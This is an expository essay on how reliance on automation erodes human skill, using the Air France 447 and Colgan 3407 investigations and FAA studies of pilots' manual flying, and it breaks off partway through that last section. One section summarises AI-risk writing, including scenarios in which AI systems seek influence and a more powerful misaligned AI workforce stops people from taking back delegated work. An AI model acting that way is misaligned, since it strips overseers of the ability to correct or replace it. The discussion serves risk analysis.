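# Investigated air crashes and the unnoticed loss of human skill to AI

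## Crashes, slow loss of skill, and why the difference matters

People who rely on a machine for long enough can lose the ability to do its work themselves. Airline flying is the standard example. Autopilots and flight computers do most of the flying on a modern airliner, but occasionally they disconnect, and a crew that is short of practice has to fly by hand. The crew usually copes, but sometimes the aircraft crashes, as Air France 447 did in 2009 when its pilots stalled it and it fell into the Atlantic. Nobody can overlook such a crash. An independent body investigates it and publishes its findings, and regulators and airlines then change how pilots train.

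When people hand work over to artificial intelligence (AI), the resulting problems could be harder to notice than a crash. Over years, lawyers, programmers and doctors might each get a little worse at whatever part of the job they leave to an AI system, while the work stays good because the system is doing it. No single event would reveal the loss, and perhaps nobody would be responsible for checking for it. If the system then failed, the people who knew how to work without it might already have retired.

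The claim is that investigated crashes expose aviation's dependence on automation, whereas a society-wide loss of competence to AI may cause no such event, so that nobody investigates or corrects it until recovery is impossible. Either part could be wrong, because aviation may also have slow losses of skill that no crash has exposed, and a society may notice a decline without a disaster.

### Four terms

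Suppose a delivery driver has worked in one city for ten years and knows its streets. Her employer gives her a phone app that picks the route, and she follows it. This is delegation, which means handing an automated system a task that a person would otherwise do. Her delivery times improve because the app has live traffic data. Those times measure assisted performance, which is how well she and the app do the task together. Two years later, her phone stops working in the middle of a shift. Her unaided ability is how well she can find the remaining addresses without it. Deskilling means that she does this worse than she would have before she had the app, because she has stopped practising.

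The driver is invented, but her employer's position is common. He sees delivery times every day, but he only sees how well drivers manage without a phone when one dies. If the van carried a spare, he wouldn't see it even then.

A workforce can also become deskilled even if no one in it loses a skill. A driver who joined after the depot adopted a navigation app never learned the streets, so she has lost nothing. But as the older drivers leave, the depot loses their knowledge of the streets.

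### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how automation weakens skill. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with examples from the flight deck. She observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

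Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has spent a long time only watching may have become a novice again. The operator also has to take over when something has already gone wrong with the plant, so he needs to be better than average even though lack of practice has made him worse.

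Knowledge fades without use, as manual skill does, because people recall what they use often. They also learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, which classroom teaching cannot replace. To take control, operators need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that operators on manual plants might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over suddenly when an alarm sounds doesn't have that time.

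She also reported "some concern" that the automated plants of the early 1980s relied on the skills of monitors who had once been manual operators, skills that later operators would not have. And she warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure. The controller compensates as the plant drifts, so the readings look normal until the drift exceeds what the controller can correct. She recommended that automatic systems fail obviously. She was writing about machinery there, but the point extends naturally to human skill, since an AI system that makes up for its user's fading ability keeps the output steady in much the same way.

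Bainbridge's paper argues from studies of operators and experience in plants. It does not estimate how fast skill fades or how much practice would maintain it. It shows that the systems that fail least give people the least practice, and so may need the greatest investment in training. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues revisited her ironies in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (2012) because society as a whole had come to depend on complex technology. They used case studies from three domains to find where the ironies persisted.

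The operator in Bainbridge's plant has a duty to take over when the automation fails, so sooner or later an emergency tests his skill. Many people who delegate to AI have no such duty. When the system goes down, they wait for it to come back or open a different one, so their unaided ability may go untested for years.

### The corrective loop

A corrective loop is the chain from a signal of trouble, through investigation and finding, to a change in practice. It has five links, and a reader can check each one separately for any skill in any job.

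1. A signal. Something has to happen that people notice and cannot easily explain away. A crash qualifies. A weak first draft that an AI system has tidied before anyone reads it does not.
2. Someone whose job is to investigate. It is not enough that somebody could look into the matter. A person or body needs the duty to do so, and access to the records.
3. A finding about cause. The investigator has to be able to tell lost skill apart from a broken part or bad luck, which takes evidence of what the people involved actually did.
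4. A body that can change practice. This might be a regulator, a profession or an employer, so long as it can make people train differently.
5. Enough time left. Some people must still have the skill, and some of them must be able to teach it.

The chain fails if any one link does. At the delivery depot, a dead phone and forty late parcels are a reasonably good signal, and the manager may well ask what happened. He finds that the battery ran flat and buys chargers. He is right about the battery, but the chargers don't improve the drivers' knowledge of the streets. The chain failed at the third link even though there was a signal, an investigator and a budget.

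The fifth link is a comparison of durations. Call the time from the start of a decline to its recognition the detection delay, and the time from recognition to a change in practice that takes effect the correction delay. The recovery window is the time during which enough skill and enough teachers remain to rebuild the ability. If the window also runs from the start of the decline, then correction works only when

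detection delay + correction delay < recovery window.

A crash quickly ends the delay in detecting lost skill, provided that investigators trace the crash to that loss. Without a crash, the delay has no obvious upper limit, which is the core of the worry about AI.

### Catastrophe without a starting gun

Several writers have argued that AI could cause a catastrophe gradually. They were more concerned with loss of human control than with loss of skill, but each took a position on whether there would be warning signs.

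Paul Christiano told the story in two parts in *What failure looks like* (2019), a post on the forum LessWrong. In the first, machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure quickly, such as fewer reported crimes, than the goals they care about, such as fewer crimes. Institutions increasingly base their decisions on the measurable goals, and human reasoning gradually loses its influence over where society is going. Christiano thought there might be no "discrete point" at which people agree that things have gone wrong. Much of the public would have a vague sense of trouble. Educated people would sincerely disagree, partly because people really would be getting richer for a while, and partly because the appearance of prosperity is one of the things the system has learned to produce.

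Christiano's second part does contain events. Some AI systems come to seek influence, and from time to time one fails badly. He expected that society might not respond until it had a clear warning shot. But if people are good at catching small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one, and the loop may lack the event that starts it. Eventually society reaches a point where it could not recover from many automated systems failing together.

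In replies to comments under the post, Paul Christiano wrote that the gradual phase he described "could be pretty brief" to an onlooker, and that an AI takeover might follow about a year later. He also said his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh gave the distinction its current names in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). The decisive hypothesis is that existential risk from AI comes from abrupt, large-scale events that cause human extinction or an unrecoverable decline. The accumulative hypothesis is that smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". In her example, set in 2040, a cyberattack on power grids across three continents causes the collapse of a world already made fragile by manipulation, surveillance and economic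 instability.

So Kasirzadeh's slow path also ends in something like a crash, but it comes too late to learn from. She was more hopeful than Christiano about warning signs, at least in principle. She proposed a network of bodies that would monitor different sectors and share data, much as financial regulators track risk across the banking system, and would act as disruptions approached a threshold. She acknowledged that she didn't yet know which signals to watch for or where to set the thresholds.

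*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argued that people could lose influence without any triggering event. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests largely because they need human labour and thought, it argued, and as AI replaces both, these systems will drift away from what people want even if no AI system seizes power. The paper said people would "not necessarily" notice and coordinate to stop this. Its first reason mainly concerned coordination. Firms that profit from replacing people can use the money to shape policy and opinion, so each system people might use as a brake comes under pressure from the others. Separately, it argued that growth and apparent prosperity could keep people from noticing the shift in power. It proposed metrics, including AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions made by AI, but acknowledged that many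 of these systems have no outside reference point to measure against.

Kulveit and colleagues also came closest to the subject of skill. They described "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop investing money and time in an ability because they expect AI to take it over, so the skill starts to decline before the automation arrives. In Christiano's account, human reasoning becomes weak relative to that of machines, which could happen without anyone getting worse at anything. Kasirzadeh's scenario does not include loss of skill among its risks. Anyone who cites these works to support a claim about deskilling has to add a step that the works mostly leave out.

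*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) has since adopted this idea in its classification of risks, treating the lack of a single defining event as a key characteristic of gradual loss of control. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objected that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes matters worse, and depict a society sliding towards disaster with no meaningful opposition. Historically, he argued, people interpret new technologies, quarrel over them and organise against them. His objection is slightly overstated, since Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries and for negative feedback that holds until some threshold. But she does not model who would push back, or how, and he is right that this matters to the forecast.

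The objection may be weaker for loss of skill than for loss of jobs, because workers who lose their jobs know it and can organise, while a worker whose ability fades as her output holds up has no grievance to organise around. But Jedlička stresses that people act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not the belief is accurate. A widespread belief that AI is making people worse at their jobs could set off a correction before anyone had measured a decline, or one that nobody needed.

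### Why anyone would need the skill back

Most abandoned skills are no great loss, and maintaining all of them would leave a society little time for anything else. The concern applies to functions that people may one day have to take back from an AI system. The system might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers and users did not intend, or it might make persistent errors. It might also become unavailable because of an outage, an attack or a supplier's decision to withdraw it.

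If the system is unavailable, people need enough skill to keep the work going without it, perhaps at a lower standard. If it is wrong, somebody first has to notice. Bainbridge pointed out long ago that when a computer makes the decisions because human judgement is not good enough, it is impossible for a human to check them.

Human skill may not be enough if an AI system is misaligned. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI employees and then wanting to undo it. They would have no other option left, and the AI workforce, by then far more powerful than people, could stop them. Retaining human skill would help with the first problem but do very little about the second. The case for preserving skill is therefore strongest for failures that are partial or come early.

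### Three claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of AI and competence often fail to separate the claims that skill is declining, that the decline is unnoticed, and that it is irreversible. Each can be true without the next. The delivery driver may know that she has forgotten the back streets, and she might relearn them in two weeks without the app.

To show that skill is declining, researchers have to measure unaided ability more than once or against a fair comparison group. Figures for assisted performance cannot show whether skill has declined. Researchers have done such studies of unaided ability for some tasks, but a decline among one study's participants does not establish a decline across a profession.

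It is harder to argue that the decline is unnoticed, because every good study that documents a decline makes it slightly better known. The claim still holds in a narrower form, because researchers can know about a loss of skill while the bodies that set training requirements don't, or those bodies can know about it without treating it as anyone's responsibility. The corrective loop depends on what those bodies know.

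Whether the loss of a skill can be reversed depends on who has lost it. A practitioner who has let a skill lapse may recover it with practice, but a workforce that never had the skill needs teachers, and if none are left, it has only the manuals. Bainbridge's view of learning suggests that manuals would not be enough. She thought that people who were taught a process in theory, without operating it, would understand little of what they were told and remember even less.

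## How a crash changes pilot training

In 2009 two airliners crashed within four months of each other after a pilot on each pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down. Colgan Air 3407 hit a house near Buffalo, New York, on 12 February, and Air France 447 fell into the Atlantic on 1 June. Both crews held every licence the rules required. After the crashes, regulators changed the rules on training, which took about ten years to complete. Investigators and regulators dated each step, so readers can follow both cases through the five links of the corrective loop and see how long each link took.

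### Air France 447

A wing produces lift only while its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is fairly shallow. If a pilot raises the nose too far for the aircraft's speed, the airflow over the wing breaks up and the wing loses much of its lift. This is called a stall, and the pilot recovers by lowering the nose.

France's air accident investigator, the Bureau d'Enquêtes et d'Analyses (BEA), reconstructed the flight almost second by second in its *Final Report* (2012). The Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 216 passengers and 12 crew. Soon after two in the morning, the captain went to rest and left two copilots at the controls. At 2:10:05 the aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet when ice crystals probably blocked its Pitot probes, the small forward-facing tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. The flight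 computers also switched to a backup mode called alternate law, which does not prevent the pilots from stalling the aircraft.

Under the procedure for lost airspeed readings, pilots should set a known nose angle and engine power, which keeps the aircraft safe while they look up more exact values. Neither copilot called for it. The copilot in the right-hand seat took the controls and, while countering a roll to the right, pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds. At that altitude, the A330 could climb steeply only by losing speed, and it was soon gaining up to 7,000 feet a minute. The other copilot called out that they had lost the speed readings, read the warning messages aloud in no clear order, and told his colleague several times to descend. The nose came down somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing.

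At 2:10:51 a stall warning began to sound. It continued for 54 seconds, and neither copilot ever mentioned it. The pilot flying applied full thrust and kept pulling back. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and started to fall. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected, the aircraft was dropping at 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still up. It hit the sea at 2:14:28. The left-hand speed display had been wrong for only 29 seconds, and all three displays agreed again before the captain came back.

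The design of the aircraft made matters worse. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings and the stall warning stopped. If the pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by pulling back, and the warning stopped.

### The search for the recorders

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the standards for accident investigation in Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. The aircraft had crashed in international waters, so Annex 13 required the country that had registered it to investigate. Air France alerted the BEA at about 7:45 that morning, and two investigators left for Brazil that evening.

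The investigators had little evidence to work with. The aircraft had sent automatic maintenance messages as its systems failed, and about three hours after the crash an officer at Air France's maintenance centre thought they indicated a problem with the Pitot probes. But the messages did not show what the pilots had done. That information was in the two flight recorders, one for the aircraft's data and one for cockpit sound, which were 3,900 metres underwater.

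Each recorder carried an acoustic beacon. In June 2009 ships towed listening devices past the wreckage on two successive days without picking up a signal. Sonar searches in the summer of 2009 and the spring of 2010 also failed, although the second covered about 6,300 square kilometres. The BEA then reviewed the earlier searches and decided to search the areas they had missed, starting close to the last known position. On 2 April 2011, 22 months after the crash, an underwater vehicle found the wreckage about 6.5 nautical miles from that position. A recovery team raised the recorders in early May, and by 15 May investigators had all 1,300 recorded parameters and two hours of cockpit sound.

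The BEA made recommendations about pilots only after that month. Its first *Interim report* (2009), published in July 2009, gave the initial facts and no analysis. *Interim Report n°2* (2009), published that December, made six recommendations about recorders, beacons and how regulators test probes against ice, but none about pilots. *Interim Report n°3* (2011), published on 29 July 2011, eleven weeks after the recorders had been read out, recommended that pilots practise flying by hand near the stall at high altitude. If the search had ended in 2010, the crash might have been remembered mainly as a problem with probes. The loop would have failed at the third link, as it did for the depot manager who bought chargers.

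### Would another crew have done the same?

The recorders showed what the pilots did, but their bad reaction could have been an individual failing, in which case new training for everyone else would be pointless. The BEA therefore set up a human factors group, including pilots from airline regulators, a cognitive scientist and a doctor, to assess whether a different crew in the same situation would probably have responded in the same way.

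For comparison, the BEA examined thirteen earlier flights on which an A330 or A340 had lost reliable airspeed in cruise. All thirteen crews kept the aircraft within safe limits and, apart from five deliberate descents, within about a thousand feet of their altitude. Yet the BEA found no sign that any of them had applied the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The stall warning sounded on nine of the flights. In a wider set of seventeen such events, many crews reported that the warning had surprised them and that they tended not to believe it.

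The long climb was unusual, although two pilots at the Brazilian airline TAM had done something similar in November 2003. When iced probes caused their autopilot to disconnect, both pulled the nose up, one as far as his stick would go, but they pushed it down hard when the stall warning sounded. Other crews normally failed to use the procedure, and the BEA thought they could well ignore the first stall warning too.

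The BEA's explanation was largely about practice. Neither copilot had trained in hand flying at high altitude. They had experienced stalls in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions at about 10,000 feet, where they expected the warning and had prepared their response. At cruising height the margin before a stall is much thinner. Routine flying did not provide the missing practice, because airline pilots did not fly by hand at that height. The BEA concluded that existing training limited pilots' ability "to acquire or maintain basic airmanship skills". In the six months before the crash, the copilot who was flying had logged 368 hours but made only 16 landings.

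This is only partly a case of deskilling. The copilots could not have lost the ability to hand-fly an A330 near its ceiling, because nobody had taught it to them. They are more like the delivery driver who joined the depot after the app was introduced. A crash also lets investigators see a crew's unaided ability only once, with no earlier measurement for comparison, so it can show that a skill was missing without showing that the skill had declined. Several of the causes the BEA listed had nothing to do with skill, such as the lack of a clear message in the cockpit that the airspeeds disagreed.

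The BEA also asked why nobody had noticed the problem sooner. Air France, Airbus and the regulators had discussed probe icing, and Air France had begun to replace its older probes. But they treated the risk as under control because a procedure for lost airspeed existed and no earlier incident had ended in an accident. They didn't notice that crews weren't using the procedure. The French regulator's inspectors, who checked the airline on the ground and in flight, never found the copilots' weakness in hand flying. They had followed the rules for oversight, but on an ordinary flight an inspector mostly sees pilots flying with the help of automation.

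### What the BEA recommended

The BEA issued 41 recommendations: 16 in the two later interim reports and 25 new ones in the final report. Press counts differ because journalists counted different batches. *AF447 Report Triggers Alarm Bells* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2011) gave ten, the number in the third interim report, while *Expect the Unexpected* (Werfelman, 2012) counted more than two dozen in the final report.

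The central recommendation for pilots came in July 2011, when the BEA asked the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the European Union's regulator, to make airlines run regular exercises in hand-flying the approach to a stall and the recovery from it, including at high altitude. Eight of the 25 later recommendations also dealt with training or simulators. In these, the BEA asked for practice in every backup mode of the flight controls, exercises to check that pilots understood the physics of high-altitude flight, and higher standards among instructors. Two of the eight dealt with surprise. Simulator sessions had become repetitive and crews usually knew roughly which failure to expect, so the BEA wanted EASA to bring real surprise into them.

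It also tried to fix the part of the system that had missed the thirteen earlier flights, by recommending compulsory analysis of how crews behave in incidents, not just of the equipment. If regulators had required this before 2009, flights that landed safely could have revealed the problem.

### What makes the investigation work

The BEA opened its report by stating that its only aim was to improve safety and that it did not apportion blame or liability. Annex 13 centres on the same idea. This principle helps investigators get information from people who have something to lose by sharing it. Five airlines gave the BEA data on the thirteen earlier incidents, four of which had happened at Air France. The airlines might have been less forthcoming with a body that could fine them.

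Investigators also need to be independent of the regulator, because the regulator's own rules may be at fault, and a regulator running the inquiry would then have to criticise itself. The rules were at fault in this case, since the crew had done the training that the law required. The BEA therefore criticised EASA and the French civil aviation authority, the DGAC, and judged the DGAC's organisation and methods of oversight inadequate.

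Other countries also take part in an investigation under Annex 13. The American investigator took part because an American company had made the engines, and the British and German investigators helped with the search at sea. The BEA sent its draft final report to the participants for comment before publishing it. This gives people with an interest in disputing a weak finding the chance to challenge it before publication, and anyone else can challenge it afterwards.

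Investigators cannot order anyone to act on a finding, but the European regulation on accident investigation requires whoever receives a recommendation to reply within 90 days. The recipient must tell the investigator what it has done or is considering, or give its reasons for doing nothing.

In the United States, similarly, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates. The NTSB can issue subpoenas but not rules, and the Secretary of Transportation must formally answer its recommendations within 90 days. The NTSB is an independent federal agency outside the Department of Transportation, and its members vote on a probable cause at a public meeting. France's BEA is attached to the ministry that also houses the DGAC, although the law protects its independence in running an investigation. American law bars the use of NTSB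 reports in civil suits for damages, and the board's investigation generally takes priority over those of other federal agencies. In France, a criminal inquiry into a fatal crash runs alongside the safety investigation, and neither controls the other.

Pilot training changed without waiting for the French courts, which took far longer than the BEA. A lower court acquitted Air France and Airbus in 2023. On 21 May 2026, almost 17 years after the crash, a Paris appeals court convicted both companies of corporate manslaughter and fined them €225,000 each, according to CNA's *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* (2026). Airbus said it would appeal, so the question of guilt is still not settled. Daily Sabah's *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026) reported that the court faulted Air France for not training pilots for icing of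 the probes. The airline's lawyer had told the court that Air France had the means to train crews at high altitude but "sincerely believed it was unnecessary".

### Colgan Air 3407

The first crash, the American one, was Colgan Air 3407, a twin-engined turboprop approaching Buffalo at night. According to the FAA, it was at first too high and too fast. The crew slowed it down, but then let the speed fall too far. When the speed dropped to the top of the red and black low-speed warning bar on the speed display, the stick shaker came on, rattling the control column to warn of a stall, as the NTSB explained in a letter to the FAA after the crash. The captain pulled back on the control column, and the aircraft stalled and crashed about five nautical miles from the airport. All 49 people on board and one on the ground were killed, according to the NTSB's case page, *Loss of Control on Approach*.

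On 2 February 2010, almost a year after the crash, the NTSB announced that it attributed the stall to the captain's inappropriate response to the stick shaker (CAPA, 2010). According to Flying's *The Mystery of Colgan 3407*, the NTSB put his mistake down to startle and confusion. The magazine itself suggested that modern training gave pilots too little practice at recovering from a full stall. The BEA reached a similar conclusion about Air France 447, which involved a very different aircraft.

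The parallel has limits, because Colgan 3407 is weaker evidence about automation. The NTSB's full report, *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010), lists safety issues including stall training, fatigue, failures to monitor the instruments, pilot professionalism and the handling of pilots with weak training records, but not loss of skill through automation. In both cases, though, the people had met the standard. The NTSB's first finding was that the Colgan crew were properly certificated and qualified under federal regulations, and the qualification itself needs attention if pilots who hold it respond to a stall warning by pulling back on the controls.

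Congress passed the Airline Safety and Federal Aviation Administration Extension Act six months after the NTSB's report, and it became law on 1 August 2010. The Act required airlines to train pilots to recognise, avoid and recover from stalls and upsets, in which an aircraft's pitch, roll or speed unintentionally goes well outside the normal range. It gave the FAA 14 months to finish a rule on crew training.

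The FAA was already working on that rule before the crash. According to its *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013), the agency set up a committee on crew training in May 2004 and received the committee's recommendations in April 2005. It published a proposed rule under the same title (2009) on 12 January 2009, exactly a month before Colgan 3407 crashed. The crash gave Congress a reason to set a deadline for this slow reform and to specify what the rule had to contain. The FAA missed the deadline by about two years.

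The FAA published the final rule in the Federal Register on 12 November 2013. It put new emphasis on pilots' manual handling skills and added recovery from stalls and upsets to the training airlines had to provide. Airlines had until 12 March 2019 to comply with the main new requirements, partly because many simulators could not reproduce a full stall accurately and operators had to upgrade them first.

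Congress also demanded a change that followed less clearly from the crash. A separate FAA rule, published on 15 July 2013, required airline copilots to hold the same grade of licence as captains, which normally takes 1,500 hours of flying. Both Colgan pilots already had more hours than that, so the pressure to act after a crash may produce some measures that do not address its cause. The rule also unintentionally covered some commuter copilots, and the FAA (2013) corrected it that December.

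### Where the ten years went

EASA's guidance to airlines on training pilots for upsets took effect in May 2016. From 20 December 2019, a later regulation added this training to the courses for new commercial and airline pilots.

| Step | Colgan 3407 | Time since crash | Air France 447 | Time since crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 12 February 2009 | | 1 June 2009 | |
| Investigator's finding on the crew's response to the stall | 2 February 2010 | 1 year | 29 July 2011 | 2 years 2 months |
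| Final report | 2 February 2010 | 1 year | 5 July 2012 | 3 years 1 month |
| Regulator adopts new training requirements | 12 November 2013 | 4 years 9 months | May 2015 (airlines); December 2018 (new pilots) | 5 years 11 months; 9 years 6 months |
| Requirements apply | 12 March 2019 | 10 years 1 month | May 2016 (airlines); December 2019 (new pilots) | 6 years 11 months; 10 years 6 months |

In the American case, the investigation took one year out of ten. The FAA took another three years and nine months to turn the finding into a rule, and airlines then had five years and four months to comply. In the European case, the missing recorders added almost two years, but most of the time still passed after the finding. A crash seems to do little to shorten the correction delay, which depends on how fast regulators write rules and airlines prepare for them.

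The last of these requirements took ten years to take effect, but some pilots began training differently long before then. In the summer of 2009, Air France added a simulator session that covered high-altitude flight in alternate law and an approach to a stall. That September, Airbus recommended a session of high-altitude hand flying to the airlines that used its aircraft. This was more than a year and a half before anyone had heard the cockpit recording. The companies could act on what they had guessed, reasonably well, from the maintenance messages, while a regulator generally needs a finding before it can bind every airline.

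Equipment changed even faster. Air France had replaced the last of its older probes by 11 June 2009, ten days after the crash. Changing how thousands of pilots respond to a warning takes longer than ordering and fitting a part, because it requires instructors, simulator time and several years of recurrent courses.

The table leaves out the detection delay before the crash. Nobody knows when pilots' handling at high altitude became inadequate, or whether it had ever been adequate. The TAM flight gives a rough minimum. If its crew was already responding badly to iced probes in November 2003, the weakness was at least five and a half years old when Air France 447 crashed, and nearly eight by the time the BEA recommended a remedy. One flight is weak evidence for a date, but it suggests that even in aviation a shortfall in skill can last for years if everyone lands safely.

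Aviation could correct its training this slowly because it had a long time in which to recover the lost skill. Pilots who had learned on less automated aircraft were still flying, and some of them taught. Manufacturers also had test pilots who regularly stalled aircraft as part of their job. There were therefore people who could design and teach the new courses.

### Did the new training work?

Regulators can show that airlines now give the training. It is harder to show that pilots respond better because of it.

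The accident record is a poor guide to whether the training has helped. Airliners rarely stall, so several years without such a crash prove little. In the thirteen earlier incidents, every crew landed safely, but none had used the procedure. Someone who judged pilots by outcomes in early 2009 would have concluded that they handled the loss of airspeed well. The same reasoning could mislead an observer today.

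Pilots who have trained for a failure may still not recognize it in flight. All three pilots of Air France 447 had done an unreliable-airspeed exercise in the simulator during the 2008–2009 training season, and both copilots had done it within the previous six months. They still did not connect the exercise with what they saw in the cockpit. The BEA thought the exercise had been too unlike the real failure. In the simulator, the speed readings might disagree without any warnings, and the crew knew what was coming. Over the Atlantic, the crew saw a run of messages, none of which identified the problem.

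The new courses answer that criticism by including full stalls, higher altitudes and some surprise, so there is good reason to expect them to work better than the old ones. But the BEA also found that no method existed for checking whether a training programme was adequate. A fair test would confront pilots with an unexpected stall months after the course and compare them with similar pilots who had not taken it. Researchers have run similar experiments in simulators, but with small groups, and pilots who respond well in a simulator may not do so at night over the ocean. Regulators changed the training based on two well-investigated crashes, without first measuring how airline pilots in general responded to stalls, so any improvement since then is hard to measure.

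## Aviation's own slow loss of manual skill

Thirteen years before the crashes of 2009, pilots had already told American regulators that heavy use of the autopilot was weakening their basic hand-flying skills, and a government team had published the warning. People in the industry could see the problem without a crash, but they found it much harder to measure it or get anything done about it.

### The warning of 1996

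A crash had prompted that report too, although the main issue was a conflict between the crew and the autopilot. On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 people. The FAA then set up a team to study how pilots and automated flight decks work together. It included members from NASA and the European regulators, with advisers from three American universities. The FAA's *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996) is mostly about confusing autopilot modes, poor design and inadequate training, and includes a short warning about manual skill near the end.

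That passage nearly describes Air France 447. The team worried about pilots who used automation a lot or flew long-haul, because they made only a few manual takeoffs and landings a month. Pilots also rarely experienced an aircraft's limits or trained in how it handled at high altitude. On some MD-11s and A300-600s, the autopilot had already disconnected at high altitude, leaving the pilots with an unbalanced aircraft in conditions they hardly knew. A comment supplied by a pilots' union put long-haul flying at "2 to 3 landings per month", which is about how often the copilot flying Air France 447 had landed.

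The FAA team based this warning on incidents, accidents and what pilots and airlines had told it, and gave no test scores. It recommended that the agency encourage training in advanced manoeuvres and reconsider how much recent practice long-haul pilots needed.

The team also expected resistance. People in the industry had repeatedly told its members that a design or training course must be safe because it had never caused an accident. The team thought this ignored the errors and near misses that usually precede accidents. It considered the accident rate too blunt to show whether, for example, a longer training course had helped. So it asked the FAA to collect data on such errors and near misses, while acknowledging that economic pressure discourages safety changes that have no strong tie to an accident.

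The follow-up was slow. In January 1997 a British minister told Parliament that the UK regulator was still considering the report's 51 recommendations (Hansard, 1997). By October 2006 the FAA's advisers and the industry had begun a study to update the report (Flight Safety Foundation, 2006). The new report reached the FAA in September 2013 and the public that November (AIN, *Flight Deck Automation Group Publishes Recommendations*, 2013). Both 2009 crashes happened during the study.

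### What the regulator still did not know

The FAA issued an alert to airlines, *Manual Flight Operations* (SAFO 13002), on 4 January 2013, a few months before it received the new report. The FAA said that an analysis of normal flights, incidents and accidents had found an increase in manual handling errors. It warned that continuous use of the autopilot could weaken a pilot's ability to recover quickly when something went wrong. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload was low, but did not require them to.

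The alert could not have given pilots the practice that the Air France crew lacked. In the airspace above 29,000 feet where aircraft fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically, airlines must use the autopilot to keep that separation, so the alert suggested hand flying outside that airspace. Airline pilots can practise hand flying at those heights only in a simulator.

The updated report (PARC/CAST, 2013) came from a working group set up by an FAA advisory committee and an industry safety team. Over 60 per cent of the accident reports it reviewed identified a manual handling error as a factor. But this category includes missing a taxiway and setting the wrong flaps as well as mishandling a stall, and an error does not show that the pilot's skill had declined.

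Almost every group PARC/CAST interviewed mentioned a possible decline in manual skill, but few had direct evidence, because airlines did not usually collect data on it. The groups also disagreed on which skills made up manual flying and how much skill was enough. This makes the FAA's "increase in manual handling errors" hard to interpret. Pilots might have become less skilled, or observers and investigators might have started looking for such errors more carefully.

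In July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214 crashed short of the runway at San Francisco after its crew let the speed fall too low. Two members of Congress, concerned about this and other recent accidents, asked for an audit of how the FAA oversaw training in the use of automation. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General visited nine airlines, chosen at random from 81, and published its findings in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016).

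The auditors found that the FAA had no way to determine how often pilots flew by hand. Senior officials estimated that pilots used automation 90 per cent of the time, but nobody had checked this across the industry. Only two of the nine airlines had analysed how much their own pilots used the autopilot. Two airlines discouraged hand flying in normal conditions. One of these restricted it to "low-threat" environments, and its managers told the auditors that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in one. The FAA had not found out whether its 2013 alert had led to any more hand flying.

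Twenty years after its own team's warning, the FAA could not say how much practice pilots were getting, let alone how well they flew. In May 2017 it issued another alert, SAFO 17007, which again encouraged manual flying in training and on ordinary flights, according to AeroSafety World's *Maintaining Manual Skills* (2017). This time the agency planned to follow up with a questionnaire, *SAFO Survey for Training*, asking some 324 respondents what airlines and other operators had done in response. The answers could show whether policies had changed, but not whether pilots flew any better.

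### What pilots forget

Researchers can measure unaided ability directly by testing pilots in a simulator with the automation off. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General cited a test, published in 2010, in which 30 experienced American airline pilots flew with basic instruments only. On a five-point scale where 4 met the FAA's standard, their average scores ranged from 3.2 for takeoffs to 2.4 for holding patterns, the loops that aircraft fly while waiting to land. Yet 80 per cent said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. They may have overestimated how much they practised, or it may not have been the right kind of practice, since a pilot who flies by hand usually still has a flight director, a display that shows which way to move the controls.

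In December 2014, Casner, Geven and colleagues published a more detailed experiment, *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. They tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, in a NASA simulator. All had learned to fly by hand without a flight director, but only two said they still practised it even sometimes.

In the first part, the pilots followed a programmed route with the autopilot, then by hand with a flight director, and then by hand without one. Casner and colleagues counted how often the pilots strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude. During the arrival, pilots missed 4 of 48 assigned speeds with the autopilot on, 11 of 48 by hand with the flight director, and 7 of 48 by hand without it. These differences were not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that the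 pilots' skills at scanning the instruments and moving the controls were mostly intact. The conclusion is reasonable, but with only 16 pilots the test could easily have missed a moderate loss.

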